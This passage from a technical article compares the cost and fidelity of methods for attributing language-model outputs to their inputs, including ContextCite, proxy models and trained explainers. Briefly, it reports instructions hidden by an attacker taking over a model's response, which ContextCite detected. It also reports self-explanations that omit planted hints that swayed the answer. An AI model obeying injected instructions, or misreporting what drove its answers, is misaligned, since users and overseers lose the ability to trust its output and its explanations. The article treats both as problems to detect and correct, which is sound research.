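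The largest saving comes from the smaller model. It doesn't have to come up with the large model's response, only to estimate how probable that response is with and without each sentence. If the large model has P parameters and the small one P′, the speed-up is P/P′. On HotpotQA, scores from Llama's 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from the 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. A tester can also use the small model only to choose a share α of the sentences, and then score those with the large model. The speed-up is then

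(n − 1) / [ (P′/P)(n − 1) + α(αn − 1) ]

The 8-billion-parameter model selected ten sentences per question, and these included 85 per cent of the sentences that stood out in the large model's scores.

| Worked case, 40 sentences | Tokens read | Operations (trillions) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain occlusion, 70B model | 46,800 | 6,552 | 1 |
| With stored computation | 23,400 | 3,276 | 2 |
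| Paragraphs first, keeping 2 of 10 | 12,480 | 1,747 | 3.75 |
| 8B model chooses 10 sentences, 70B model scores them | 46,800 + 2,700 | 1,127 | 5.8 |
| 8B model only | 46,800 | 749 | 8.75 |
| 1B model only | 46,800 | 94 | 70 |
| 1B model, stored computation, paragraphs first | 6,240 | 12 | 525 |

The speed-ups in the last row multiply to give 2 × 3.75 × 70 = 525. The formulas leave out the small model's first pass over the full prompt and over the shortened one, and including these lowers the figure to about 430. Liu and colleagues reached speed-ups of more than 300 times in their experiments.

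The fast scores are less accurate than the exact ones, but how much less depends on what they are compared with. In HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences that support each answer. At 300 times the speed, agreement with those markings fell by only 10 per cent, while agreement with the large model's own scores fell further. A small model can apparently find the sentences that contain the answer, but is less good at reproducing how much the large model relied on each one, which matters more to someone who wants fidelity. Small models from another family, such as Mistral 7B standing in for Llama 70B, also did somewhat worse than Llama's own small models.

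### Why scoring a response can cost less than writing it

With its shortcuts combined, AttriBoT attributed a response 30 times faster than the large model wrote it. An average HotpotQA answer took 18 GPU-seconds to write (a GPU-second is one graphics processor working for one second), so attributing it would take about 0.6 GPU-seconds.

Because the response already exists, a single pass through the model can compute the probability of every token in it. Scoring a 300-token response takes one pass, compared with 300 to write it.

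Writing a 60-token self-explanation with a 70-billion-parameter model moves 8,400 gigabytes from memory, because the hardware fetches the whole model for each token. In the worked case, the combined shortcuts take about 15 trillion operations, including the first readings, compared with 8.4 trillion for the explanation. But the small model occupies only 2 gigabytes and runs about 20 times, so the hardware moves about 40 gigabytes. On hardware that serves one user, the attribution should therefore finish first, even though it takes more arithmetic.

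For someone who runs open models on their own hardware, testing with a small model can therefore take less computing time than asking the large model for its reasons. The advantage shrinks on a busy server, where one fetch from memory serves many users at once. It also depends on using the small model. If both of AttriBoT's headline figures describe the same setting, plain occlusion with the large model takes at least ten times as long as writing the response. Even with stored computation and paragraph-first testing, the large model would still take between one and two times as long.

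Customers who pay by the token and test the same model they use still face the price difference from the previous sections. They can save more by making fewer calls.

### Fewer calls than sentences

Occlusion needs one call per sentence even if only two sentences matter. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that a statement often depends on only a few sentences of a long prompt. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the results for randomly shortened prompts. It drops each sentence with probability one half and converts the probability p of the original response to log(p / (1 − p)), which a linear model fits better because it can take any value, unlike p. The fit minimizes the squared error plus λ × Σ|wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the weight of sentence i.

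The added term, called a LASSO penalty, increases with every nonzero weight. The fit therefore gives most sentences a weight of exactly zero and leaves a few with large weights, which serve as the attributions. Unlike LIME, ContextCite counts all copies equally, no matter how much text was removed from them.

In the main example, Llama 3 8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Thirty-two copies were enough to show that two of the sentences accounted for most of the response. Occlusion would have taken 98 calls, and Kernel SHAP would have taken 2,244 with its default settings.

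Thirty-two measurements can determine 98 weights if few of the sentences matter. Suppose that only one does. The probability of the response is high in the copies that contain it and low in the others, so the 32 results form a pattern of highs and lows that matches the sentence's presence and absence. The chance that any given other sentence has the same pattern is one in 2^32, or about one in four billion. For k relevant sentences out of n, the number of copies required grows in proportion to k × log n. Doubling a text from 98 to 196 sentences would raise the number of copies by only 15 per cent if the number of relevant sentences stayed the same.

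On news summaries and two question sets, ContextCite with 32 copies matched or beat occlusion at finding the sentences whose removal most lowered the probability of a statement. Using more copies, up to 256, improved the scores further. The method can also expose instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Of 91 cases where such an instruction had taken over Llama 3 8B's response, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source in 90. This result is a strong argument for keeping some testing, because the hint experiments showed that many self-explanations leave out planted influences.

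Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response. They seem to count a scoring pass as equal to writing the whole response, so the estimate is probably too high for long responses. For short inputs, ContextCite saves no computation compared with occlusion. On the 20-sentence review, ContextCite's 32 copies of about 300 tokens take 9,760 units, while occlusion takes 9,700. With 98 sentences of the same length, occlusion would use about 200,000 units and ContextCite about 35,000.

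The reduction in tests depends on sparsity, which means that only a few sentences matter. A film review may well not be sparse, since its verdict can depend slightly on nearly every sentence. If 15 of 20 sentences are relevant, the penalty can set few weights to zero. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words instead of sentences, the linear model predicted the effects of removals less accurately. They suggest this is because a statement may depend on many words and because words depend strongly on one another.

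The linear model can also fail when only a few facts matter. If five sentences contain the same fact, the response changes only when all five are missing, which happens in about one in 32 random copies. Statements that build on earlier ones cause another problem. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a response gives a man's birth year as 1990 and then his age as 34. The birth year can be attributed to the prompt, but the age may not be attributed to any part of it, because the birth year is already in the part of the response that stays fixed.

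A tester can detect a poor fit by running a few extra copies that were left out when fitting the linear model. If the linear model ranks them in roughly the right order of probability, its weights are useful. If not, the tester needs more copies or another method. Eight extra copies would add a quarter to the computation needed for 32.

### Choosing each removal from earlier results

Random removal keeps using model calls to test sentences that, given earlier results, are unlikely to have supported the response. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) instead choose each copy based on the results so far. Their method estimates every sentence's weight and the uncertainty around it. Before each call, it draws a random value for each weight from within that uncertainty and keeps only the sentences with positive values. It then runs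 the model on those sentences and updates the estimates. The early selections are almost random, so the method tries many combinations, but later ones mostly keep the sentences that have supported the response.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues removed the three top-ranked sentences and measured how similar the new answer was to the old one. A lower number is better because it means the removed sentences mattered more.

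| Calls | Adaptive choice | SHAP | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.464 | 0.598 | 0.549 |
| 40 | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.537 |
| 60 | 0.418 | 0.444 | 0.529 |

Adaptive choice did better with 40 calls than SHAP did with 60. At 40 calls, its top sentence was one that people had marked as evidence in 78 per cent of 200 questions, compared with 68 per cent for SHAP. Pan and colleagues report needing up to 30 per cent fewer calls. On news summaries, their method and SHAP performed almost equally at 40 calls, perhaps because the important sentences in news articles tend to be in predictable places.

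The main comparison leaves out plain occlusion. HotpotQA has about 42 sentences per question, so occlusion could have scored each one in about 42 calls. Adaptive choice looks more useful for longer texts, where occlusion would take hundreds of calls. But it is slower for a user who can send many calls at once, because each copy depends on the previous result. At the 3.4 seconds per call quoted earlier for GPT-6 Astra, 40 calls in a row take more than two minutes.

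Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can settle too early on a poor set of sentences, and that SHAP and ContextCite may do better when the budget is large. The method also needs the probability of each token in the response, which some providers don't return.

### Explaining a cheaper model instead

AttriBoT's small models come from the same family as the large one. Closed models often have no open counterpart in the same family, so Liu, Yu and colleagues tried explaining them with cheap models from other companies. They started from the earlier example, in which 50 LIME explanations took 50,000 calls to GPT-4o and cost more than $100. They sent the perturbed copies to a proxy instead, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, and used the proxy's explanation for GPT-4o's answer. This reached over 90 per cent of the fidelity of explanations made by querying GPT-4o itself, at 9.5 per cent of the cost.

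Fidelity here is how often the explanation's simple model correctly predicts GPT-4o's output on perturbed inputs. The 90 per cent is relative to the fidelity LIME or Kernel SHAP achieves by testing GPT-4o directly, which is well short of perfect on some tasks.

Two screening steps decide when the proxy is good enough. Before using a proxy on a new task, the tester explains a sample of inputs with both models, choosing only inputs on which they give the same answer. For each input the tester calculates

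d = proxy fidelity − 0.9 × direct fidelity

and keeps adding inputs until a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above or below zero. If it lies above, the proxy passes. If 50 inputs don't settle the question, the proxy fails. After that, the tester runs both models once on every new input. If they give the same answer, the proxy's explanation stands. If they differ, the tester pays for a full explanation from the expensive model.

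The cost of the whole procedure, as a share of the cost of testing GPT-4o directly, is

(proxy explanations + full explanations after disagreements + screening) / cost of testing every input on GPT-4o

The proxy's calls cost so little that the inputs on which the models disagree account for much of the total cost. If the models disagree on 15 per cent of inputs, the saving can't exceed 85 per cent, even if the proxy is free. The table shows the resulting shares for LIME.

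| Cost as a share of testing GPT-4o directly | Film-review sentences | Exam questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best paid proxy | 9.7% | 20.7% | 8.1% |
| Proxy on the user's own machine | 7.1% | 17.8% | 3.9% |

The headline figure of 9.5 per cent matches the average for proxies run on the user's own machine, across these tasks and both LIME and Kernel SHAP. The study counts such proxies as free. With the best paid proxies, the average is about 12.6 per cent. The saving is also smaller when the target model is cheap. For GPT-4o mini, the procedure cost about a third as much as direct testing on film-review sentences.

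Screening makes proxies less attractive for small jobs, because each input in the sample needs a full GPT-4o explanation. A user with 50 inputs to explain has spent a fifth of the original $100 if the test stops after ten inputs, and all of it if the test runs to the maximum of 50. The film-review task had 2,210 sentences, so the cost of screening per sentence was much lower.

Proxies are weakest on questions that need calculation. For high-school chemistry, LIME explanations from GPT-4o predicted its output on 80 per cent of perturbed inputs. Explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's output on only 59 per cent across all questions, and on 73 per cent across questions where the two models agreed. Checking for agreement therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, but two models can reach the same answer for different reasons. The sample test should catch a proxy that often does this.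 In the study, 98.9 per cent of the proxies that passed met the 90 per cent standard, and the rest averaged over 89 per cent.

That standard is an average over a task, so individual explanations may not meet it. A proxy is also unlikely to reveal anything specific to the target model, such as a bias from its training. As with prose explanations, another model can show how models generally respond to an input. That is often enough for improving a prompt, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute about why a particular model rejected an applicant.

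The explanations worked well for improving prompts. Liu, Yu and colleagues added misleading worked examples to GPT-4o's prompt until its accuracy fell below 80 per cent, then removed the examples scored as harmful in the explanations. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy rose to 90.7 per cent with a proxy's explanations and 91.5 per cent with GPT-4o's own. Removing examples at random left it at 79.6 per cent.

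At current prices, occlusion with a proxy can also cost less than a self-explanation. Occlusion on the 20-sentence review takes 9,600 input tokens, which cost about 0.05 cents with GPT-6 Luna at the discounted rate given earlier. A 60-token explanation from GPT-6.2 Astra costs 0.24 cents. This comparison assumes that Luna can return a bare label with its probability and that its scores match Astra's closely enough, which a user would have to check first.

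### How few calls could be enough

None of these shortcuts is guaranteed to be accurate for modern language models. In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* how many calls it takes to estimate every leave-one-out effect to within a chosen error. Under a condition they call stability, the number depends on the error, not on the length of the prompt.

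They give each token a weight w between 0, where the token is fully present, and 1, where it is gone. The function φ(w) is the model's output for a given set of weights, for example the log-probability of the response. Near the full prompt, φ can be written as a Taylor series, a sum of terms of increasing degree. The first-degree terms describe the effect of each token by itself in a straight line, and higher degrees describe curvature and interactions between tokens. Stability means that the higher terms shrink quickly. For the main result, the combined size of the coefficients of degree r must be no more than

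α / 4^r

where α is a constant for the model and prompt. For an error of ε × α, the number of calls then grows in proportion to

min{ n, √(log(1/ε)) / ε }

where n is the number of tokens. The minimum is there because n calls are always enough to test every token directly. Leaving out constant factors, an error of ε = 0.01 gives about 215, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a million. Halving ε slightly more than doubles the number, whereas halving the sampling error in LIME or SHAP takes four times as many calls.

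The length doesn't matter because stability limits the total curvature, so only a limited number of tokens can have a large share of it, however many there are. The algorithm gets the straight-line effect of all tokens at once from a gradient and estimates the curvature by changing all the weights together in random directions. It then directly tests the tokens with the most uncertain estimates.

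Liaw and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no method with the same access can improve on this by more than a constant factor on every stable function. The bound also applies to a tester who can only submit shortened texts, because that tester gets less information per call. However, it describes the worst case, and 32 calls can be enough for ContextCite when only a few sentences matter. The bound also doesn't rule out methods that use the model's internals in other ways.

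The result is theoretical for now because its constants are so large. With the constants in the proof, an error of ε = 0.01 and a 99 per cent chance of success require about 114,000 calls, so direct testing would need fewer calls for any prompt shorter than 114,000 tokens. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary one because it includes higher derivatives. The experiment was a small demonstration on Llama 3.2 1B, with a question about the colour of a heat-sensitive coating and 12 passages of text. Liaw and colleagues found that the coefficients did shrink over the four degrees they measured, but they point out that testing 12 passages directly may be faster.

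The method also requires access that few users of commercial models have. The tester must be able to fade a token out gradually inside the model's attention layers and compute gradients and higher derivatives of the result. That is possible with an open model but not through an interface that only accepts and returns text. AttriBoT and ContextCite need only the probability of a given response, which a tester can get from an open proxy if the provider doesn't return it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes a method that needs only text and trains a separate network to explain new responses without calling the original model.

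## Paying for explanations once, in training

All the methods so far run new tests for every input, either on the model itself or on a stand-in that takes less compute. Getting scores for 100,000 film reviews therefore takes 100,000 separate experiments, even though the results have a lot in common. A sentence such as "I want my two hours back" will push most classifiers towards "negative" in any review. An amortized explainer is a network that learns from such experiments in advance. After training, it outputs the scores for a new review in one pass, without testing perturbed copies. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over the years that benefit from it.

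### Learning Shapley values without seeing them

The obvious way to train such a network is to show it many inputs along with their exact Shapley values. For reviews of 20 sentences, each training example would take over a million calls. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to do without the exact values. They started from the regression that Kernel SHAP solves for each input, whose solution is the Shapley values. FastSHAP trains one network to output the solution for any input, by repeating these steps:

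1. Pick a training input and a label. The network outputs a score φᵢ for each part of the input.
2. Check whether the scores add up to v(all) − v(none), the difference between the model's confidence with the full input and with an empty one. Spread any shortfall or excess equally over the parts.
3. Draw a random subset S of the parts, using Kernel SHAP's weights as probabilities, and run the model on it to get v(S).
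4. Calculate the squared error, [v(S) − v(none) − the sum of φᵢ for the parts in S]².
5. Adjust the network slightly to make this error smaller.

The earlier two-sentence review shows why this works. The first sentence alone raised the model's confidence by 0.35, the second alone by 0.30 and both together by 0.40. If the first sentence gets a score of a, the second must get 0.40 − a, because the scores have to add up to 0.40. The errors for the two possible subsets are then

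(0.35 − a)² and (0.30 − (0.40 − a))² = (a − 0.10)²

Their sum is smallest at a = 0.225, the first sentence's exact Shapley value. Neither subset gives that value by itself. The network reaches it by finding the best compromise between the two.

Jethani and colleagues proved that a flexible enough network with enough data would output exact Shapley values. They also measured how close real networks come on tables of census records, company accounts and news statistics with 12 to 96 features. Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to match the accuracy of a single pass through FastSHAP, the network they trained.

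FastSHAP can also reduce the problem of broken inputs. By default, it trains a second network to take a partly masked input and predict what the original model would output for the full input, so masked inputs are normal for this network. The drawback is that the scores then measure how informative each feature is about the original model's output, so a feature that the model ignores can get credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

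Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, simplified the training further. They ran Kernel SHAP on each training input with few copies and trained the network on the rough scores as if they were correct. This works if the errors in the rough scores average out to zero, because then

expected error against rough scores = error against true scores + variance of the rough scores

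The network can't reduce the variance, so it can lower the total only by moving towards the true scores. If the rough scores are biased, for example always too high for the first sentence, the network learns the bias too. Covert and colleagues confirmed this with a biased estimator, which gave poor results.

When trained on unbiased or nearly unbiased estimates, the network was more accurate than those estimates. On photographs divided into 196 patches, its error was similar to that of Kernel SHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 copies, although its training scores used about a tenth as many. Covert and colleagues also compared the two approaches using the same total amount of computing. Ordinary Kernel SHAP used 2,440 copies per image, while the training scores used 2,257 and the remaining computing went to training the network. The network's scores were better even with only 250 images. Training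 can therefore serve as a last step that removes noise from the scores for a fixed batch of inputs, even if no new ones arrive.

### The break-even number

For a stream of new inputs, the question is how many explanations the user must serve before the training has paid for itself. Every explanation from the trained network saves the difference between its cost and that of the method it replaces, so

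break-even number = training cost / (cost per explanation by testing − cost per explanation by the network)

Most of the compute for training usually goes to producing the perturbation scores used as examples. If these scores come from the method that the network replaces, the break-even number is at least the number of training examples. Training on 10,000 reviews that each have a full Kernel SHAP explanation takes as much compute as explaining 10,000 reviews with Kernel SHAP, plus the compute for fitting the network. Using noisier scores that take less compute lowers the break-even number.

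The table applies this to the 20-sentence reviews at the GPT-6.2 Astra prices used earlier. It leaves out the cost of training and running the explainer, which could be a small network on the user's own machine.

| Training scores for 10,000 reviews | Cost | Break-even against Kernel SHAP | Against occlusion | Against a 60-token self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, package default | $50,900 | 10,000 | 650,000 | 21 million |
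| Permutation sampling, 4 orders | $2,050 | 400 | 26,000 | 850,000 |

The number of reviews needed to recover the cost of training an explainer depends most on which method it replaces. With the cheaper training scores, that number is 400 if the explainer replaces Kernel SHAP, but 850,000 if it replaces self-explanations at a quarter of a cent each. Few users would therefore train an explainer just to save money on self-explanations, but they might do it to get scores that better match the model's behaviour. It is also uncertain whether four orders per review are enough for text, since Covert and colleagues tested feature attribution only on images.

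### A classifier that outputs scores with its label

The networks above are separate from the model they explain. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an image classifier to output the label and the scores together. The classifier uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and phrases as vectors in the same space. CLIP divides a picture into 49 patches and computes one vector for the whole picture and one for each patch. To choose a label, it compares the whole picture's vector with the vectors for the class names. The scores come from making the same comparison for each patch. This takes almost no extra computation, because the network has to compute the patch vectors anyway.

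Without special training, the patch scores are useless. On ten sets of pictures, their ranking had an average correlation of −0.15 with Kernel SHAP's. Yoshikawa and colleagues therefore ran Kernel SHAP with 500 perturbations on each of the 1.28 million training pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and trained the model on a combined error:

0.8 × classification error + 0.2 × distance from the Kernel SHAP scores

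They also trained a second copy on classification alone. Subtracting its parameters from those of the first copy leaves what they call an explainability vector, roughly the change that learning to explain made to the network. They then added 0.7 times this vector to other CLIP classifiers, which specialised in subjects such as car models, traffic signs or satellite images. The addition takes 0.8 seconds and requires no further training. It raised the average correlation with Kernel SHAP from −0.15 to 0.20, while accuracy fell only from 89.0 to 88.6 per cent.

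The Kernel SHAP scores for ImageNet took 91.4 GPU-hours and the training took 9.0, a total of 100.4. A picture then takes 0.39 milliseconds for the label and scores together, against 257 for Kernel SHAP. The break-even number is therefore

100.4 × 3,600 seconds / (0.257 − 0.00039) seconds ≈ 1.41 million explanations.

That is 141,000 pictures for each of ten classifiers, or 1.6 days if each one explains a picture every second. Yoshikawa and colleagues point out that their tests used 5,000 pictures, far too few to make up for the computation spent on training.

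The two timings are not quite comparable, because the network processed many pictures at once while Kernel SHAP processed one at a time. This probably explains part of the speed ratio of about 660, since 500 perturbations should take roughly 500 times as long as one pass. The break-even number hardly depends on this ratio, though. If Kernel SHAP took only 500 times as long, the network would save less time per explanation, but the 1.28 million explanations used for training would also take less time to produce. The break-even number would then be about 1.45 million. Using fewer training pictures would lower it much more, and the 250-image result suggests this may be possible.

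To test fidelity, Yoshikawa and colleagues masked patches in order of their scores and measured the change in the model's confidence. They ran four versions of the test on ten image datasets. The scores from the single pass matched or beat Kernel SHAP's in 36 of the 40 comparisons and beat random scores in all 40. On traffic signs, masking the top-scored patches lowered the probability of the predicted label by an average of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for Kernel SHAP's scores and 0.29 for random ones.

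That is a strong result for an explanation that adds almost no computation, but Kernel SHAP was a weak baseline. With 49 patches, the SHAP package would use 2,146 copies by default, over four times as many as the study used. Two runs with 500 copies on the same model agreed on only about three or four of the ten most important patches. The trained network's explanations matched the first run slightly better than the second run did, probably because training averaged out some of the noise. The tests also excluded every picture the model misclassified.

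A control experiment by Yoshikawa and colleagues raises a more serious doubt. They shuffled the Kernel SHAP scores so that each training picture got another picture's scores, then repeated the training. A network trained this way can't learn which patches matter in a particular picture, only what scores usually look like, for instance that patches near the centre tend to matter more than those in the corners.

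| Average over ten sets of pictures | Rank correlation with Kernel SHAP | Same top patch as Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation training | −0.147 | 0.9% |
| Trained on shuffled scores | 0.190 | 7.9% |
| Trained on real scores | 0.204 | 13.2% |

The network trained on shuffled scores achieved 96 per cent of the gain in rank correlation, but only 57 per cent of the gain in finding the top patch. Most of the improvement in the overall ranking therefore came from learning a typical pattern. Information about the individual picture helped mainly in finding the top patch, but even the network trained on real scores chose a different top patch from Kernel SHAP for about 87 per cent of pictures. On handwritten digits, where the pictures look much alike, the network trained on shuffled scores found the top patch slightly more often than the one trained on real scores.

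Yoshikawa and colleagues compared the shuffled version only with Kernel SHAP's scores and did not run the masking tests on it, so a typical pattern that ignores the input might also have won many of the 36 comparisons. Anyone who trains an explainer can run the same control with one more training run, because the scores to be shuffled already exist. Without this control, a good average result doesn't show that the scores respond to the input.

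### Training directly on removal tests

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer to rank the regions of a picture without using perturbation scores as training examples. The explainer learns from how well its ranking does on removal tests and on the reverse test, which restores the top-ranked regions to a blank picture and measures how quickly the model's confidence rises.

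Networks learn from the effects of small changes, but a small change in one score usually leaves the ranking the same. Schinagl and colleagues replaced the strict ranking with a soft one, in which a region can belong partly to the top group. If two regions with scores of 0.51 and 0.52 are candidates for the last place, the test partly fades out both. A slight rise in one score then changes the test picture slightly, and the network can learn from the effect.

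Each test uses 16 steps instead of going through every region, so training takes much less computation than running 500 perturbations per picture. Training took 4.5 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs). The published break-even numbers are based on those 4.5 hours of elapsed time, but the 100.4 hours in the CLIP study are GPU-hours, so the last column counts the time on all four GPUs.

| Method replaced | Seconds per picture | Break-even, published | Break-even, GPU time |
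|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.6 | 1,190 | 4,800 |
| TIS | 1.17 | 14,070 | 56,000 |
| ViT-CX | 0.86 | 19,190 | 77,000 |

All three methods perturb each picture separately and are slower than the Kernel SHAP runs in the CLIP study. Their slower speed also lowers the break-even number. Compared with Kernel SHAP at 0.257 seconds, the break-even number would be about 270,000. This figure is rough because the timing comes from a smaller classifier on different hardware, but it suggests that fewer training hours account for a factor of about five. The rest of the gap between 1,190 and 1.41 million comes from the studies' different comparison methods and ways of counting hours.

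The explainer did slightly better than TIS on the standard removal test (0.138 against 0.142; lower is better) and slightly worse on the restoring test (0.611 against 0.638; higher is better). It took 0.016 seconds per picture. Training on removal tests gives an explainer an even greater advantage on them than occlusion has, so Schinagl and colleagues also tried two other tests. The explainer came first on one, which fills the gaps with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, and second to MDA on the other.

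### Language models trained to predict their own behaviour

Language models that haven't been trained to explain their answers often leave out what influenced them, most clearly when the influence is a planted hint. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to correct this through training. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice exam questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end, and recorded whether the hint changed its answer. Then they trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether the answer would change and what the original model would answer without the hint. They also trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same task.

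| Predicting Qwen3-8B's answers without the hint | Completely correct |
|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time, though the answer changed in about half of the cases. Training therefore made a large difference, and a model learned to predict itself much better than another model learned to predict it. The same advantage appeared when Li and colleagues altered Qwen's internal activations instead of its prompt (64.0 per cent for the copy, 54.1 for Llama). In another experiment, they trained models to describe what activates particular directions inside Llama 3.1 8B. A copy of that model did better on its ordinary activations than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, so the advantage can outweigh a difference in size.

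This is more encouraging than the earlier comparison, in which another model's explanations were nearly as useful as a model's own. Training seems to bring out information about the particular model that prompting does not. In the hint experiment, part of the copy's advantage may have a simple explanation. A copy of Qwen can answer the question itself, and its answer is a very good guess at what Qwen would answer without the hint, whereas Llama often answers differently. This would give the copy a real advantage even if it had no information about how the hint affected the original.

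The training also doesn't yet save any computation on this task. Someone has to specify which part of the prompt to test, and the copy's prediction then takes one call. Removing the hint and running the original model also takes one call, and gives the right answer every time. A trained copy would use less computation if it could predict the effects of 20 removals in one answer, or identify an influence that nobody had asked about. It could also save computation with a model that reasons at length before answering, if the copy could make its prediction without that reasoning. The saving is clearer for the internal directions, because the usual way to describe one is to run the model on many texts and search for a description that fits.

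The copy explains the original model, not itself. Li and colleagues kept the original fixed and changed only the copy, so a user would have to run two models. They recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high. The hints in the experiment all had the same form, so the results don't show whether the copy would also report other kinds of hints, such as a remark about a professor's opinion.

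### Rewarding explanations that agree with tests

The copy of Qwen learned to answer a fixed question about one removal, whereas *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* describes training a model to explain its answers in ordinary prose. For each exam question, the model wrote an answer and five explanations. LIME then scored each word of the question for its effect on the answer and on each explanation. If the answer depended mostly on "sails" and "windy", a good explanation should depend on those words too. The training pushed the model towards the explanation whose scores ranked the words most like the answer's did, and away from the one whose ranking differed most.

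The gains were modest. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions, the average rank correlation between answer and explanation rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the correlation for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When the model was trained only to imitate the best explanations, without bad ones for contrast, the average correlation dropped to 0.11. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation for the worst explanations barely changed, from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

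Each training question needed LIME scores for one answer and five explanations, at 500 perturbations each, or 3,000 runs. A user could use the same number of runs to pick the best of five explanations from the untrained model. Explanations picked this way had an average correlation of 0.31, far higher than training achieved. But the user would then already have LIME scores for the answer, which are themselves an explanation.

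This training also does not check whether explanations are accurate in what they say about the words they draw on, which readers need. It rewards explanations for drawing on the same words as the answer, so an explanation could depend heavily on "windy" and still misdescribe its role.

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a reward that is closer to the explanation's content. The task is to answer questions about a long document and cite the sentences that support each statement. A citation is an explicit claim about which sentences matter, so removal can test it. The reward for a citation is

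[log p(R | full document) − log p(R | document without the cited sentences)] + [log p(R | cited sentences only) − log p(R | full document)]

where R is the statement. The first bracket is comprehensiveness in terms of log-probabilities, and the second is sufficiency with the sign reversed, so that high is good. The terms for the full document cancel, so two passes are enough to score a citation:

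log p(R | cited sentences only) − log p(R | document without the cited sentences)

The model proposes several citations for each statement, and training favours those with the higher reward, so no person has to mark the right sentences. As with other removal tests, a limit on length is essential. The training improved citation quality by up to 5.3 points on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark where another language model judges whether the cited text supports the statement. This doesn't establish fidelity, since a sentence can support a statement that the model would have made without it. The reward, however, measures how much the model depends on the text. After training, the only extra computation is generating the citation tokens.

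For the film reviews, the model could name the two or three sentences that decided its label, and training could reward the choices that pass a removal test. This would build on an existing strength, since self-explanations already seem better at naming a group of important words than at ranking them.

### When the model or its inputs change

A perturbation method tests the current model, while a trained explainer's scores reflect the model as it was when the explainer was trained. If the model has changed since then, nothing in the scores shows that they are out of date.

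Schinagl and colleagues demonstrated this by retraining an image classifier with a small white circle in every picture of sunglasses. The retrained classifier recognised all the test pictures of sunglasses that contained the circle. The explainer, which they had trained on the original classifier, highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle, so its explanation looked sensible but left out what a user would most need to know.

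They could correct this by adjusting the explainer on the picture in question, using removal tests on the new classifier. Over five rounds of adjustment, the scores moved to the circle. Three rounds take 0.55 seconds, over 30 times as long as the single pass, so the correction brings back part of the computing time that training was meant to remove. The user also has to suspect a problem first, and average scores may not reveal one. When Schinagl and colleagues applied an explainer to a related classifier it had not been trained on, its overall fidelity score fell by only 9 per cent.

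Updates also change the break-even calculation, because the explainer has to save as much computing time as its training took before the classifier is next replaced. Suppose a service explains 20,000 pictures a month and replaces its classifier every three months. That makes 60,000 explanations per version, just enough to justify training Schinagl and colleagues' explainer instead of using TIS, but not enough to justify it over ViT-CX. Updates affect Yoshikawa and colleagues' method less. If the new classifier starts from the same version of CLIP, the owner can add the existing explainability vector in under a second. Only a change of the underlying model requires the 100 GPU-hours again. Customers of a commercial language model have less control, since the provider decides when to change it, and they have to pay for new calls to get new training scores.

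Unfamiliar inputs cause similar trouble even if the model stays the same. The proof that FastSHAP recovers exact Shapley values applies to inputs like those in the training data. An explainer trained on film reviews will still output a full set of scores for a restaurant review, or for a film review written as a poem, but those scores may be little more than a typical pattern. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with signals such as heart recordings. They used FastSHAP's training method to make their explanations about 1,000 times faster. The fast version remained faithful on real recordings but was less faithful on artificial signals with little structure to learn from. They recommend the fast version for real data and keep the slow method as the reference.

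## Checking a cheap explanation and using it to guide testing

An outdated trained explainer still produces sensible-looking scores, and a false self-explanation looks much like a true one. Detecting either problem requires testing the explanation on the model. This takes far fewer model calls than attribution by perturbation, because the explanation already suggests which parts of the input to test.

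### Removing the cited sentences

Suppose a model labels the 20-sentence review "negative" and cites sentences 4 and 11 as its reasons. The cheapest check is to delete both sentences and ask for the label again. The shortened prompt has 460 tokens, so the call costs 465 units, or 0.37 cents at the GPT-6.2 Astra prices used earlier. That is more than the 300 units the explanation cost, but about a twentieth of the cost of occlusion.

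If confidence in "negative" falls from 0.95 to 0.55 (invented figures), the label depended on those sentences. But deleting any two sentences might lower the confidence somewhat, so the drop doesn't show that these two mattered more than the other 18. A fair check is to compare it with the drop from deleting two sentences at random. A user with many reviews can measure the effect of random deletion on a few hundred of them and use the average for the rest.

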